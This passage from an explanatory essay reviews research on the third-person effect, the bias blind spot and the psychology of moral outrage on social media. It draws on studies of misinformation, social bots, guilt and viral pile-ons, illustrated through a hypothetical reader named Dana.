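The gap also appears outside media. Narciso, Mendonça and Mata found in *A Meta‐Analysis of Self–Other Differences in Prejudice* that people think others are more prejudiced than they are themselves, by an average of 0.71 standard deviations. The results varied very widely between studies, but the average is close to the gap for undesirable messages. Dana's opinion about rage bait may therefore come less from what she knows about feeds than from a general habit of thinking better of herself than of strangers.

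### Misinformation and the gullibility of strangers

Researchers studying social media have mostly asked about false information. In *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, Altay and Acerbi (2023) asked 300 people in Britain and 302 in the United States to rate how well various people could identify false or misleading news, on a scale from 1 to 7 where higher numbers meant greater ability.

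| Whose ability | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| One's own | 5.14 | 5.13 |
| Friends and family | 4.18 | 4.17 |
| People in general | 3.47 | 3.27 |

In these surveys, 77% of participants thought they were less vulnerable to misinformation than people in general, and 18% thought they were more vulnerable. Altay and Acerbi warn against treating all of the 77% as overconfident, since some of them must be right.

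Most people could be right to say they are less vulnerable than average. Suppose eight people in ten are hard to fool and score 2 for vulnerability, while the other two are very easy to fool and score 7. The average is 3, so eight of the ten are below it. But if everyone judged correctly, their ratings of themselves would also average 3, the same as their ratings of people in general. A gap between the two averages therefore means that somebody is mistaken, as long as the respondents resemble the people they are rating. The gap alone isn't enough to tell whether they are wrong about themselves or about others.

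Altay and Acerbi recruited their respondents through a website that pays people to take part in research, and the typical participant had a bachelor's degree, so the sample may not have closely resembled the public. Still, the researchers think their respondents were too pessimistic about other people. In other surveys, people have been fairly good at recognising false news, and better at that than at recognising true news.

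People with a low opinion of the public's ability to spot misinformation also saw it as a greater danger, with a correlation of 0.26 in Britain and 0.30 in the United States. Their opinion of their friends and family made almost no difference. In a second pair of surveys, with 599 people, those who were more worried about misinformation said they would be more willing to like and share alarming headlines about it. So the belief that strangers are easily fooled may help such posts spread, although participants only said what they would do.

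*Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether encountering a threat changes how people think it affects them. Social bots are accounts run at least partly by software, often posing as people. In two experiments, 964 people looked at 20 Twitter profiles, half of them apparently bots, and tried to identify the bots without being told whether they were right. Before and after the task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much bots had influenced them and the average social media user.

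| Perceived influence of bots | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| On oneself | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| On others | 3.1 | 3.5 |

The gap grew by only about a tenth of a point, from 1.1 to 1.2. People evidently took bots more seriously after the task, and they raised their ratings of how much bots affect them nearly as much as their ratings of how much bots affect everyone else. The experiments had no control group, so Yan and colleagues can't rule out that people changed their answers just because they were answering the same questions a second time.

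Participants' average confidence that they could recognise a bot also fell, from 4.8 to 4.2 out of 7. Confidence before the task barely predicted how many profiles people identified correctly, accounting for less than 1% of the differences in their scores, and confidence afterwards had no reliable connection with their scores.

Fu and Li (2026), in *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, collected 726 questionnaires about AI-generated misinformation and found that respondents recognised that it easily influenced them too. This counts against the idea that everyone believes themselves immune. It doesn't show that people consider themselves as vulnerable as others, because a person who rates her own vulnerability at 6 and other people's at 8 admits to being easily influenced but still thinks others are more so.

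One possible reason for this candour is that being fooled by a convincing fake is less embarrassing than being fooled by a clumsy one. Another is that people's knowledge differs. *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect* (2026), which covers AI-generated health misinformation, suggests that understanding AI may affect people's judgements of influence more than knowing about health does. Someone who knows how easily software can produce a plausible doctor's letter might be less sure of spotting a fake one.

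### Who gets angry at social media

No survey appears to have asked people how much the outrage in a ranked feed affects them and how much it affects others, which is a separate question from the effects of misinformation and bots. People do expect the personalisation of online political news to affect others more than themselves, but that concerns which news people see rather than the anger it causes.

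Riedl, Whipple and Wallace (2021), in *Antecedents of support for social media content moderation and platform regulation*, come closest to answering this question. In spring 2019, they asked 1,022 American internet users how much social media content influenced them, made them angry, and made them upset. They then asked the same three questions about "other adults". On a scale from 1 to 10, people gave themselves an average of 4.8 and other adults 7.1. The gap is about one standard deviation, somewhat larger than the usual gap for undesirable messages.

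Respondents rated other adults further from the middle of the scale than they rated themselves, so a habit of guessing near the middle when unsure can't explain the result. The respondents also roughly matched American internet users in age, gender and race, so the two averages should have been about the same if they had all judged correctly.

Part of the gap may come from whom people picture when they think of other adults. If Dana pictures the few people who write most of the angry posts, she will overestimate how angry social media makes the average person, even if she is right about herself.

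Riedl and colleagues averaged the answers about influence, anger and upset together, so the gap for anger alone could be larger or smaller. They also asked about social media content in general, so the answers would have covered anger at a rude comment or a football result as well as anger at a moral wrong. Applying the third-person findings to outrage in ranked feeds is therefore an inference. It is fairly safe for rage bait, since hardly anyone would be proud to fall for it, but less safe for outrage at a real injustice, where people might claim to be more moved than others.

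In the same survey, people rated the good that platforms do slightly higher for themselves (5.2) than for society (5.0). This reversal is much smaller than the gap for anger and influence, and the questions were not quite parallel.

The survey also offers some support for Davison's idea that people act on how they expect media to affect others. The more strongly respondents thought social media content affected other adults, the more they wanted platforms to moderate it. The effect they perceived on themselves didn't reliably predict their support for moderation. But opposition to censorship predicted their views more than three times as strongly as the effect they perceived on others, which didn't reliably predict whether they wanted the government to regulate platforms.

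### The bias blind spot, study by study

A person who thinks a feed has made others angry may believe only that those people have strong feelings. Self-exemption goes further, because it is the belief that other people's judgement is distorted while one's own is not. Pronin, Lin and Ross studied that belief directly in *The bias blind spot*, which does not mention feeds.

In the first of three surveys, 24 Stanford students read descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for successes and blaming failures on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own tendency to show these biases at 5.3 on average, and the average American's at 6.8. They rated one of their parents about the same as themselves.

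Stanford students may well reason better than the average American, so in the second survey 30 students compared themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank from 1.4 points to 0.8 and was statistically reliable for only four of the eight biases. The researchers also asked about procrastination, fear of public speaking, and the planning fallacy (the tendency to underestimate how long a job will take). The students rated themselves no less prone to these than their classmates, and if anything slightly more.

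In the third survey, 76 travellers at San Francisco's airport compared themselves with the other people flying that day. They rated themselves about half a point less prone than others to biases that people rarely notice in themselves. There was no gap for biases that people do come to notice, such as trusting a borrower who never repays. But the biases that go unnoticed were also mostly the more embarrassing ones, so the gap could reflect ignorance of one's faults, reluctance to admit them, or both.

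If these findings carry over to feeds, people should be more willing to admit that a post made them angry than that it misled them. Dana knows that she was furious at lunch, but she could not tell from her feelings at the time that she was overestimating how many supporters of the other party would enjoy the joke.

#### Keeping to one's answer after a warning

In the next study, 91 Stanford students compared themselves with the average Stanford student on three good qualities, such as dependability, and three bad ones, such as selfishness. Of these, 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that 70 to 80% of people do this, and the researchers gave them a chance to change their minds by asking how an accurate, objective measure would rate them.

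| Answer of those who had rated themselves better than average | Share |
|---|---|
| The objective measure would be less flattering | 24% |
| It would agree with my ratings | 63% |
| It would be more flattering | 13% |

About 60 students therefore stood by their ratings or thought they had been too modest. Some were surely right, but if only half of the 91 students (about 46) could be better than average, at least 14 of the 60 were wrong. These figures don't show which ones, and the students, who had all read the same warning, couldn't tell either.

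This study is probably the closest of the three to the situation of someone who has read about rage bait. Knowing that a bias is common did little to persuade the students that they had just shown it. But the warning described people in general and gave the students no evidence about their own dependability or selfishness, so they had little reason to revise their answers.

#### Two people judging the same test

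In the last study, Pronin and colleagues gave 20 pairs of students an invented test of social intelligence. They told one person in each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly, regardless of their answers. Both then rated how valid the test was. In 15 of the pairs, the person told they had done well rated the test higher, and these people gave it an average of 4.5 out of 7, compared with 2.1 from their partners.

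The scores were random, so they contained no information about the test's quality. The difference in ratings must have come largely from how people felt about their scores. The researchers then described this self-serving bias to the participants and asked how much each person's score had influenced that person's rating of the test. Participants thought the scores had influenced their partners (4.3 out of 7) more than themselves (3.6).

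Most of this difference came from the high scorers, who thought the low scorers were complaining because they had done badly. The low scorers saw only slightly more bias in the high scorers than in themselves. The researchers acknowledge that each person judged a partner with the opposite result, so the study can't show whether people see more bias in anybody else or only in those who disagree with them. Its numbers are also rough, because the main comparison had only 15 pairs.

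### Why people would see themselves this way

Pronin and colleagues explain the blind spot partly by the evidence available to people. Dana can examine her own thoughts and reasons to find out whether she is biased. She can't do that for anyone else, so she goes by what they do and what she knows about human nature. But people have little direct access to the processes that produce their judgements, and a bias seldom feels like one. When Dana looks inward, she finds a cruel joke and good reasons to be angry, but not the model that predicted she would reply. When a colleague shares a furious post, she sees only the post, and can easily imagine that a feed prompted him to share it.

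A second part of the explanation is naive realism, which Robinson and colleagues had earlier seen signs of in students' views on abortion. A naive realist expects other reasonable people to agree with her once they have the facts. When someone doesn't, she looks for something wrong with that person, and bias is a convenient explanation. This reasoning feels fair to her because she is assuming only that she sees things accurately, as people normally feel they do, and not that she is cleverer than anyone else.

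This would reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. People generally assume that others share their opinions, yet they exaggerate how extreme their opponents are. According to Pronin and colleagues, people expect others to agree with them, and when someone doesn't, they conclude that the person is biased and therefore more dogmatic than he really is.

A simpler explanation is that people like to think well of themselves. This explains the reversal with admirable messages, since it is more flattering to say you were moved by a charity's appeal than by a cigarette advertisement. PsyPost quotes the researcher Jang, whose team surveyed 1,299 Americans about fake news, as saying that voters tend to think they are smarter than others and hard to influence with falsehoods.

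However, vanity doesn't easily explain the result for procrastination. Few people are proud of procrastinating, yet the Stanford students didn't claim to do it less than their classmates. The reversal isn't decisive either, because someone who cried at a charity's appeal can remember crying but has no such memory of other people. The two explanations also support each other, since a person who can't detect a bias in herself has nothing to stop her from believing the more flattering account.

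In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich asked people about well-known errors from research on judgement. People again thought that others were more prone to most of these errors than they were. This blind spot was no smaller among those with greater cognitive ability or more careful habits of thought, and if anything it was slightly larger among the more able.

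People without a blind spot were also no better at avoiding the errors. Admitting to biases is therefore a weak sign of good judgement, and Dana wouldn't become harder to mislead just by admitting that she could be misled. However, these were mostly errors in reasoning problems, and responding to an infuriating political post is a different task.

### Bias in people one dislikes

A comparison with "the average person" doesn't specify whom people have in mind, which matters a great deal in politics. In *Everyone I don't like is biased*, Walker and colleagues (2026) asked participants to compare themselves with particular people. Participants saw themselves as considerably less biased than the average survey respondent and than someone they knew and disliked. But they did not see themselves as less biased than someone they knew and liked, much as the Stanford students had not seen themselves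 as less biased than their parents.

In two further experiments, Democrats and Republicans thought they were somewhat less biased than supporters of their own party and much less biased than supporters of the other. In all three experiments, how warmly participants felt towards the other person statistically accounted for how biased they thought that person was. This could be because dislike makes people see others as biased, or because people dislike those whose judgement they already think is poor.

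The same pattern has appeared outside American politics. Pronin, Lin and Ross mention early results from Northern Ireland, where nationalists and unionists each thought their opponents were more likely to let emotion overrule reason and to distort the past to suit their own side. Altay and Acerbi cite earlier work in which people saw members of an out-group as especially vulnerable to misinformation, and suggest that this is why many Democrats like the theory that fake news elected Trump in 2016.

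Dana would probably find it easiest to believe that feeds have distorted the judgement of people who vote for the other party, harder to believe it of people who vote for hers, and hardest to believe it of herself. Her feed may widen these differences. In Piccardi's experiment on X, a week of extra hostile posts made people feel colder towards the other party. If feeling colder towards people makes them seem more biased, those posts would also make the other party's supporters seem more manipulated. Nobody has yet tested whether the posts have this effect.

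## Why does one's own outrage feel justified, and when is it?

Dana could change her mind about a restaurant without feeling that she had let anybody down, but doubting her outrage at the flood joke feels like making excuses for the man who provoked her. If she asks herself whether she is too angry, she seems to be asking whether it is really so bad to mock people who have lost their homes, and she is sure that it is.

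*The Aptness of Anger*, by the philosopher Amia Srinivasan (2017), helps explain why outrage feels justified. It contrasts being disappointed by a friend's betrayal, which means wishing the friend hadn't done it, with being angry about it, which implies that the friend shouldn't have. Anger therefore includes a moral judgment, which dislike of a restaurant does not. But that judgment is about the act, so someone could be right that the act was wrong and still be angrier than it deserves, or angry with too many people.

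Doubts from other people are even harder to accept. If a colleague tells Dana that she is only angry because an algorithm showed her the post, he is talking about what caused her anger when she wanted to talk about her reasons for it. Srinivasan points out that bigots dismiss anger in much the same way, putting a woman's anger down to shrillness or a black man's to thuggishness to avoid asking whether either has something to be angry about. Dana has good grounds to resist being dismissed like this, but her colleague could still be right about the cause, because people can be angry about a real wrong and also be affected by influences they haven't noticed.

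### Causes that the angry person does not see

People get angry at wrongdoing even when nobody they know is watching, which suggests that their anger isn't for show. Jordan and Rand (2019) suspected in *Signaling when no one is watching* that reputation affects this private anger too. Other people are usually watching in daily life, so it may be easier to react as though they always are than to check each time.

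In seven anonymous online experiments, 8,440 people rated their outrage at a player who had 30 cents and refused to share it equally with a stranger. Some participants only gave this rating, while others could also share 30 cents of their own with somebody else. Sharing money is a better sign of good character than condemning a selfish person, so people who could share had less to gain from condemning. If outrage depended only on what the selfish player did, both groups should have been equally outraged.

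People who had no chance to share rated their outrage at 35.2 out of 100, compared with 30.2 for those who could share. The gap is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, but fairly consistent. It was significant in five of the six experiments that used a scale combining anger, deserved punishment and bad character, and in the one other experiment, which measured only anger. It also held among people who understood that no other player could affect their pay, in the two experiments that tested this.

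Jordan and Rand acknowledge that they can't tell whether people felt more outrage or only reported more. Their explanation also fits punishment better than outrage. If people react out of habit, those who deliberate less should be more affected. That was true when participants could pay to punish a selfish player, but not when they only rated their outrage. The offence in the study, keeping 15 cents from a stranger, was also much smaller than the ones that fill a feed.

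Concern for reputation doesn't always make people careless. In *How Reputation Does (and Does Not) Drive People to Punish Without Looking*, Jordan and Kteily (2023) found that observers preferred punishers who had looked at opposing views first, and that people looked more often when others could see whether they did. On most platforms, though, Dana's followers can see her angry reply but not whether she read anything before writing it.

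Guilt may have a similar effect. *A cleansing fire* (Rothschild and Keefer, 2017) reports five online studies, with 963 American adults in the final samples. In one study, participants read an article that blamed climate change on either American or Chinese consumers. They then rated, out of 7, their outrage at oil companies, whose role the article had not mentioned, and their guilt about their own effect on the environment. Half rated their guilt first, and half rated their outrage first.

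| Whom the article blamed | Outrage at oil companies | Guilt, if asked before outrage | Guilt, if asked after outrage |
|---|---|---|---|
| American consumers | 5.1 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Chinese consumers | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Reading that Americans were to blame made participants angrier with the oil companies, and those who had already expressed this anger felt less guilty. The guilt might have faded while they answered the other questions, so the next study gave some people an unrelated questionnaire of the same length. Among participants who had read that Americans were to blame, those who could express outrage ranked their own moral character above that of 78% of the people they knew, compared with 68% for those who got the unrelated questions.

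In the last study, participants first reported how guilty they felt about the harm American consumers do to sweatshop workers. Those who felt guiltier were more outraged at corporations, unless they had just written a few sentences about what made them a good person. Writing this seems to have reassured them that they were good, as outrage would otherwise have done.

These results are only suggestive. Several of the important differences only just reached statistical significance, the last study had 81 people, and no independent team appears to have repeated the work. Rothschild and Keefer also admit that some participants may have been partly angry with themselves for buying the goods in question. Guilt also doesn't explain most outrage. In the first study, its correlation with outrage was 0.39, so it accounted for about 15% of the differences in outrage between people. Rothschild and Keefer's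 follow-up, *Righteous or Self-Righteous Anger?* (2018), found the link between guilt and outrage only among people who are not especially sensitive to injustices done to others.

In an interview with Dolan (2017), in *Study: Guilt predicts expressions of moral outrage*, Zachary Rothschild warned against using this research to dismiss opponents' outrage. He said that concluding "our outrage is genuine, and their outrage is not" would be another self-serving bias. Guilt predicted outrage among both liberals and conservatives, and the researchers had found similar effects when the target was illegal immigrants, whom conservatives more typically blame, instead of corporations.

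The research also doesn't show that anyone is faking outrage. Rothschild says in Bowdoin College's *Rothschild* (2017) that consciously pretending to be angry would undermine the process. If Dana had meant to give to an appeal for the flood victims but never did, both lines of research would predict a slightly angrier reply to the joke. She would mean every word and, as far as she could tell, would be angry only about the joke.

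### Different standards for one's own side

People also judge the same act differently depending on who did it. Rothschild and Keefer describe an experiment in which British and American participants read about torture. Participants were more likely to call it morally justified if their own group had carried it out than if another group had.

In *Moral Hypocrisy* (2007), the psychologists Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno let people choose between a quick, pleasant task and a long, tedious one, leaving the other for somebody else. People who took the pleasant task judged their choice to be fairer than observers did when a stranger made the same choice. Observers were also more lenient if the selfish person belonged to their own group, even though the researchers had only just created the groups.

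Judgements of motive differ in a similar way. Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges, in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (2014), surveyed 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. People on each side said that their own group was fighting more from love of its members than from hatred of its enemies, and said the reverse about the other group. Each side's description of itself contradicts the other side's description of it, so both cannot be right. When the researchers offered Americans money for accurate answers about the opposing party, the bias shrank, so people may know more about their opponents' motives than they usually bother to use.

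If a supporter of Dana's own party had joked about a flood in a county that votes the other way, she might well have disliked the joke. But she would probably have found it easier to see him as exasperated by years of bad policy, and would have been less likely to call him hateful.

### Anger that fits what happened

None of these influences makes a person's outrage mistaken. The flood joke is just as cruel even if guilt made Dana angrier. Srinivasan calls anger apt when it is a fitting response to the world. Like any warranted outrage, apt anger must respond to a real wrong and be in proportion to it. Srinivasan also requires that the person know about the wrong and be angry because of it, but does not claim that these conditions are complete.

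If a host discovers that a guest lied about enjoying dinner and stays furious for the rest of her life, her anger isn't apt, because it is out of proportion. Someone who reasonably but wrongly believes that a friend broke a promise has an excuse for being angry, but the anger still isn't apt. The same would apply to Dana if the flood joke turned out to be a forgery.

Checking whether something wrong has happened requires a standard other than anger. Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, finds Srinivasan's argument persuasive but notes that it needs an independent theory of morality to support such judgements. Two people can be equally furious about the same court ruling on abortion, one because it goes too far and the other because it doesn't go far enough, so the strength of their feelings can't settle which of them is right.

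The condition about motives matters most for the research on guilt. On Srinivasan's account, someone whose anger at a sweatshop came entirely from guilt would not be aptly angry, even though sweatshops are unjust. Fakhoury rejects this condition in *Oppositional Anger*, arguing that anger at systemic injustice can be apt even when a person's own reason for it differs from the fact that justifies it. On Fakhoury's view, a guilty shopper's anger may be apt. But hidden influences could still make it too strong. In Jordan and Rand's experiments, the selfish act was the same for both groups but their average outrage differed, so at least one group's average must have been higher or lower than the act deserved.

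Srinivasan mainly answers people who say that victims of injustice shouldn't get angry because it only makes things worse. The conservative editor William F. Buckley argued this way when he debated the writer James Baldwin at the Cambridge Union in 1965. He conceded that black Americans faced a "dastardly situation" but warned that their anger would end in self-destruction and white violence. Srinivasan grants, for the sake of argument, that anger usually makes things worse, but replies that it may still be apt. A cheating lover who says "don't get angry, or I'll cheat more" may be predicting accurately, but hasn't shown that there is nothing to be angry about.

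Srinivasan thinks apt anger is valuable in itself because it is a way of appreciating an injustice, much as a person can appreciate a painting's beauty as well as know that it is beautiful. People who must suppress such anger to stay safe therefore lose something, and Srinivasan calls having to choose between anger and safety "affective injustice". To a sceptic who says that only actions matter, Srinivasan replies that somebody who always did the right thing but felt nothing about injustice would be missing something. This reply appeals to intuition, so readers who don't share that intuition have little reason to agree.

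Only part of this defence applies to Dana. Srinivasan writes mostly about the victims of injustice and largely sets aside uninvolved third parties, although she thinks it would be parochial to say that people may be angry only about wrongs close to them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that anger involves a wish to make the offender suffer, and Srinivasan replies that a betrayed friend may want only recognition of the hurt. That is plausible between friends, but Dana has never met the man who wrote the flood joke, and she would like him to suffer.

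### Outrage as a spur to action, and as a pleasure

Outrage can also do some good. Rothschild and Keefer cite earlier studies that link it to supporting political action, joining protests and wanting to punish wrongdoers on behalf of victims. These are mostly associations, and people who already care about a cause are likely to be both angrier about it and more willing to protest. In *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan and Law, 2026), a later interview with the philosopher Stephen Law, Srinivasan says anger is most often counterproductive where no organised movement exists to channel it. Movements can train people to use their anger effectively and direct it at those responsible instead of scapegoats. She adds that plenty of anger isn't apt, and that some people are angry about real economic hardship but blame the wrong people.

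A feed can make people angry without involving them in a movement. When Dana replied at lunchtime, she didn't send anything to the flooded county or commit to a meeting on Thursday. Nguyen and Williams (2020), in *Moral Outrage Porn*, offer a way to think about such cases. They start from phrases like "food porn", which people use for pictures of exquisite meals that they can enjoy without cooking, paying or putting on weight. By analogy, moral outrage porn means representations of moral outrage that people engage with mainly for the gratification, "freed from the usual costs and consequences" of engaging with the outrageous content itself.

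Whether a post is moral outrage porn depends on how people use it, not on whether it is true. An accurate report of a massacre could be moral outrage porn for a reader who wants the thrill of condemning it, but not for one who is deciding whether to join a protest. The few dozen furious replies Dana read after writing her own are a more likely example than the joke, because she learned nothing new about the joke from them and may well have enjoyed them.

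Srinivasan could disagree with Nguyen and Williams about a reader who feels angry and then does nothing. To Srinivasan, that reader may be appreciating an injustice, which is worthwhile even if it changes nothing. But if she reads mainly for the satisfaction, she is using what Nguyen and Williams call outrage porn. The two cases can look identical to an observer, and both descriptions could be partly true of the same reader. Nguyen and Williams define the concept but leave open how much online outrage fits it.

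### Three judgements about one video

Suppose the next post in Dana's feed is a video of a county official from the other party screaming at an elderly man with a walking stick and knocking the papers out of his hands. The video is real, and nothing in the full recording excuses the official. About 60,000 people have shared it. Dana thinks that he behaved disgracefully, that officials from that party are like this, and that everybody should be talking about it.

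Dana is right that it was disgraceful, and the video is good evidence of that, but it is weak evidence that such behaviour is typical. Suppose the party has 20,000 local officials who each deal with 500 members of the public a year, or ten million encounters a year in total. The table compares two possible rates of abuse, assuming that somebody films every incident and that Dana's feed shows her the most provocative one each week.

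| How often officials abuse someone | Incidents a year | Videos Dana sees a year |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 encounters | 100 | 52 |
| Once in 1,000 encounters | 10,000 | 52 |

Abuse is a hundred times as common in the second row, but Dana's feed could look the same in both. The videos prove that such abuse happens, but she can't tell from them how often, or whether officials from her own party behave any better, just as she can't tell from a few prolific posters what a whole party thinks. Seeing such a video every week may still affect her. In-Mind's *Digital moral distortion* describes how outrage at one person can, with repeated exposure, turn into hostility towards the group that person represents.

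Whether the video deserves 60,000 shares depends on facts it leaves out. The county may have suspended the official within an hour. It may also have wrongly stopped 3,000 people's housing payments that week, which nobody shared because there was nothing to film. In that case, the attention might do more good elsewhere. But if the official is about to take charge of every care home in the state, 60,000 shares may be too few.

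The number of shares is not a reliable guide to whether outrage is justified either, because a high count can itself provoke outrage. According to PsyPost's *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics according to new study*, Curtis Puryear and colleagues found that widely shared tweets about climate change, immigration and COVID-19 often drew more angry replies. People may simply share infuriating posts more, but the team also ran experiments on nearly 1,500 people, and their work supports the idea that posts about threats to society provoke more outrage as they go viral.

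It can be fair to pay attention to one wrong and not another. Piovarchy and Siskind (2025), in *A Modest Defense of Somewhat Selective Outrage*, argue that because people have limited resources for enforcing norms, it can be sensible to focus on well-established ones, even if that sometimes means responding to lesser wrongs. They think we generally shouldn't object to someone's selective outrage without independent evidence of bad motives. On this view, we generally shouldn't call Dana a hypocrite just for caring about the official and missing the housing payments. But the argument doesn't show that 60,000 shares are the right number, particularly if a ranking system chose the video because people were likely to reply to it.

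The official's behaviour is equally wrong however common it is and however much attention the video has had. Being right that it is wrong therefore gives Dana no reason to think she is right about how typical it is or how much attention it should get. In practice, the three judgements are hard to keep apart. A friend who says that most officials aren't like that can sound as though she is defending this one.

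### When reasonable replies add up

Proportion is especially hard to judge in a crowd because nobody in it controls the total. If 60,000 people each send one angry sentence to an official, none of them has done anything extreme, but the official would need more than 80 hours to read all the sentences at five seconds each.

*The Paradox of Viral Outrage* (2018), by the Stanford psychologists Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin, reports six experiments with 3,377 people on how outsiders see crowds that condemn someone online. In the first, according to Pacific Standard's *Moral Outrage Can Backfire When It Goes Viral*, nearly 400 people saw a real post in which a white woman with black tape on her face joked about fitting in at her historically black college. They then read either two or ten replies condemning her and judged the person who wrote the first or last reply.

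Participants thought worse of a commenter when there were ten replies, even if that person had commented first and couldn't have known that others would follow. A second experiment, with 602 people, used a photograph of a woman making an obscene gesture beside a sign asking for silence and respect at Arlington National Cemetery. A single angry comment also looked worse when nine people had upvoted it than when one had, so people can form a crowd just by upvoting.

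Sympathy for the offender seems to explain the change. Monin says in de Witte (2018) that outrage goes up and up, "but at some point sympathy kicks in". When the researchers said that the man who posted a racist comment belonged to a white supremacist organisation, participants felt less sympathy for him, but they still thought worse of the people condemning him when more people did so.

Neuroskeptic reports in *Bad Mobs of Good People* that participants who had written their own condemnation did not share the observers' discomfort at the growing crowd. They still believed they were in the right as observers turned against them. They may have been right about their own comments, because each had written one reply to an offensive post, and observers approved of such replies when there were only a few.

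The effect was modest, at 0.4 to 0.5 points on a 7-point scale. Neuroskeptic notes that real crowds can be far larger than ten, which might make the effect stronger. He also notes that nearly all the offensive posts were meant as jokes and that nobody in the threads defended the people who posted them. Observers' disapproval doesn't prove that a response is excessive, because observers, like commenters, can misjudge what an offence deserves.

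In later work by Sawaoka and Monin, with 3,406 people, larger crowds made observers feel both more outrage and more sympathy towards the offender, and these reactions partly cancelled out. According to The Psychologist, observers of a larger crowd thought that condemning the offender was more normal, but also that the outrage had gone too far.

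## Can people tell whether what they read has changed them?

Most people rate the media's influence on others above its influence on themselves, but the two ratings alone can't show which is wrong. According to *The Third Person Effect*, Davison asked in 1983 whether people underestimate the effect on themselves rather than overestimate the effect on others.

The question matters for policy too. In the survey by Riedl and colleagues, people who thought social media affected other adults more also wanted more moderation. If they exaggerate the effect on others, their support for moderation is partly based on a mistake. If they instead underestimate the effect on themselves, their worry about others may be reasonable, and they may need protection as much as anyone.

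### Checking memories against records

To find out which rating is wrong, researchers need to know how much people really changed. Douglas and Sutton (2004), in *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?*, asked people for their attitudes before and after they read a persuasive text, and also asked them afterwards to recall what they had thought before. Every answer used the same statements and the same scale, which gives two measures of change:

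actual change = attitude after reading − attitude before reading

perceived change = attitude after reading − remembered attitude before reading

If Dana rates her agreement with a statement at 3, rates it at 5 after reading an article, and remembers having said 4, she has changed by two points but thinks she has changed by one. Participants also estimated their classmates' attitudes before and after reading. The classmates were in the study too, so the researchers could compare the change people saw in others with the actual change.

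In the first study, 65 psychology students at a New Zealand university rated six statements about gun control from 1 to 7. A week later they read a text from an American website defending the right to own guns. On average, they became 0.45 points more favourable to guns, moving from 2.67 to 3.11. But they remembered starting at 3.04, so they saw a change of only 0.07 in themselves, compared with 0.33 in their classmates.

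The researchers had asked the students to recall their views "before reading the material", and some may have taken this to mean that morning, not the previous week. Two further studies therefore used a control group that read nothing, and treated the difference between the groups as the actual change. One study had 87 students and a text arguing that burning fossil fuels does no harm to the environment. The other had 92 friends and relatives of students and a text arguing that fossil fuels cause damaging climate change. The researchers used the same approach in *The hidden impact of conspiracy theories* (Douglas and Sutton, 2008), with 96 British students and a text suggesting that Princess Diana's death was no accident.

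| What the text argued | Change people saw in themselves | Change they saw in others | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have a right to own guns | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Fossil fuels are harmless | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Fossil fuels are harmful | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Diana's death was no accident | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

Douglas and Sutton concluded that people judged the change in others roughly correctly but underestimated the change in themselves. The researchers had expected people to overestimate how much the warning about fossil fuels had changed them, because people might like to think that a worthy message had influenced them. But participants underestimated that change as well. Most of them already agreed with the warning, which left little room for their views to shift, and the researchers did not check whether participants saw it as a worthy message.

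The evidence that people underestimate their own change is weaker in the two fossil fuel studies than in the gun and Diana studies. The amount people underestimate is the difference between the attitude they remember starting with and the one they actually started with. The fossil fuel studies could estimate the actual starting attitude only from the control group's average, which is itself uncertain. Participants' remembered attitudes differed from that average by 0.33 and 0.22 points, and neither difference was statistically significant. The tests that did reach significance appear to have treated the average as exact. The gun study is more convincing because it followed the same people, and the Diana study because the difference was much larger.

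The claim that people are right about others is weaker. The studies found no difference between the change people saw in others and the actual change, but their samples were too small to show that the two were equal. The students in the gun study were also badly wrong about what their classmates thought. Before reading the text, they put their classmates at 3.75, when the true average was 2.67. Afterward they put them at 3.79, which was also wrong. They came close to the right amount of change only because they now supposed that their classmates had started at 3.46.

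The studies also raise a doubt about the usual survey question, which asks people directly how much a text would influence themselves and others. Participants answered that question too. If both methods measure the same thing, people who show a large gap on one should show a large gap on the other. The two gaps had a correlation of 0.40 in the study with the text defending fossil fuels, but close to zero in the gun study and the one with the warning. Douglas and Sutton trust the 0.40 most, because the other two studies had flaws in their questions or comparison groups. Still, someone who says the media sway others far more than herself may be expressing a general opinion of other people rather than something she has noticed about particular attitudes.

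### Why earlier studies disagreed

Researchers had already tried to measure how accurately people judge these effects, with contradictory results. In *Perceived impact of defamation* (1988), Cohen, Mutz and colleagues gave students defamatory newspaper articles, and the students expected the articles to affect others more than themselves. According to Douglas and Sutton, the students' ratings of other people were closer to the actual change than their ratings of themselves. Albert Gunther found the reverse in 1991, using a negative article about an American police chief, and so did Gunther and Esther Thorson in 1992, using commercials and public service announcements. In those two studies, people seemed to judge the effect on themselves accurately but overestimate the effect on others.

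Actual and perceived change are hard to compare because the researchers measured them with different questions. Gunther's participants rated the police chief from −9 to +9, and he measured actual change as the difference between the ratings of those who had read the article and those who hadn't. He then asked readers how much the article had changed their opinion, on a separate 19-point scale with "no change" in the middle. A reader who marks 2 on that scale may mean "a little", and her opinion of the chief may not have moved two points on the other scale.

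The width of the scale can decide which rating looks accurate. Suppose readers mark 1 for themselves and 3 for others. If the average rating of the police chief fell by three points, they appear right about others. On a scale a third as wide, the same loss of respect might have shown up as one point, and they would appear right about themselves. Douglas and Sutton avoided this problem by calculating both kinds of change from the same scale, which is a good reason to give their results more weight, though each study had fewer than a hundred people.

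The defamation experiment also bears on rage bait. Cohen and colleagues found that when the article came from a source biased against its subject, readers discounted it themselves but assumed that others would be even more influenced. Dana knows the man who wrote the flood joke wanted to hurt people, and she may think knowing this protects her. She may not assume that other readers have noticed it too.

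### Remembering the old belief as the new one

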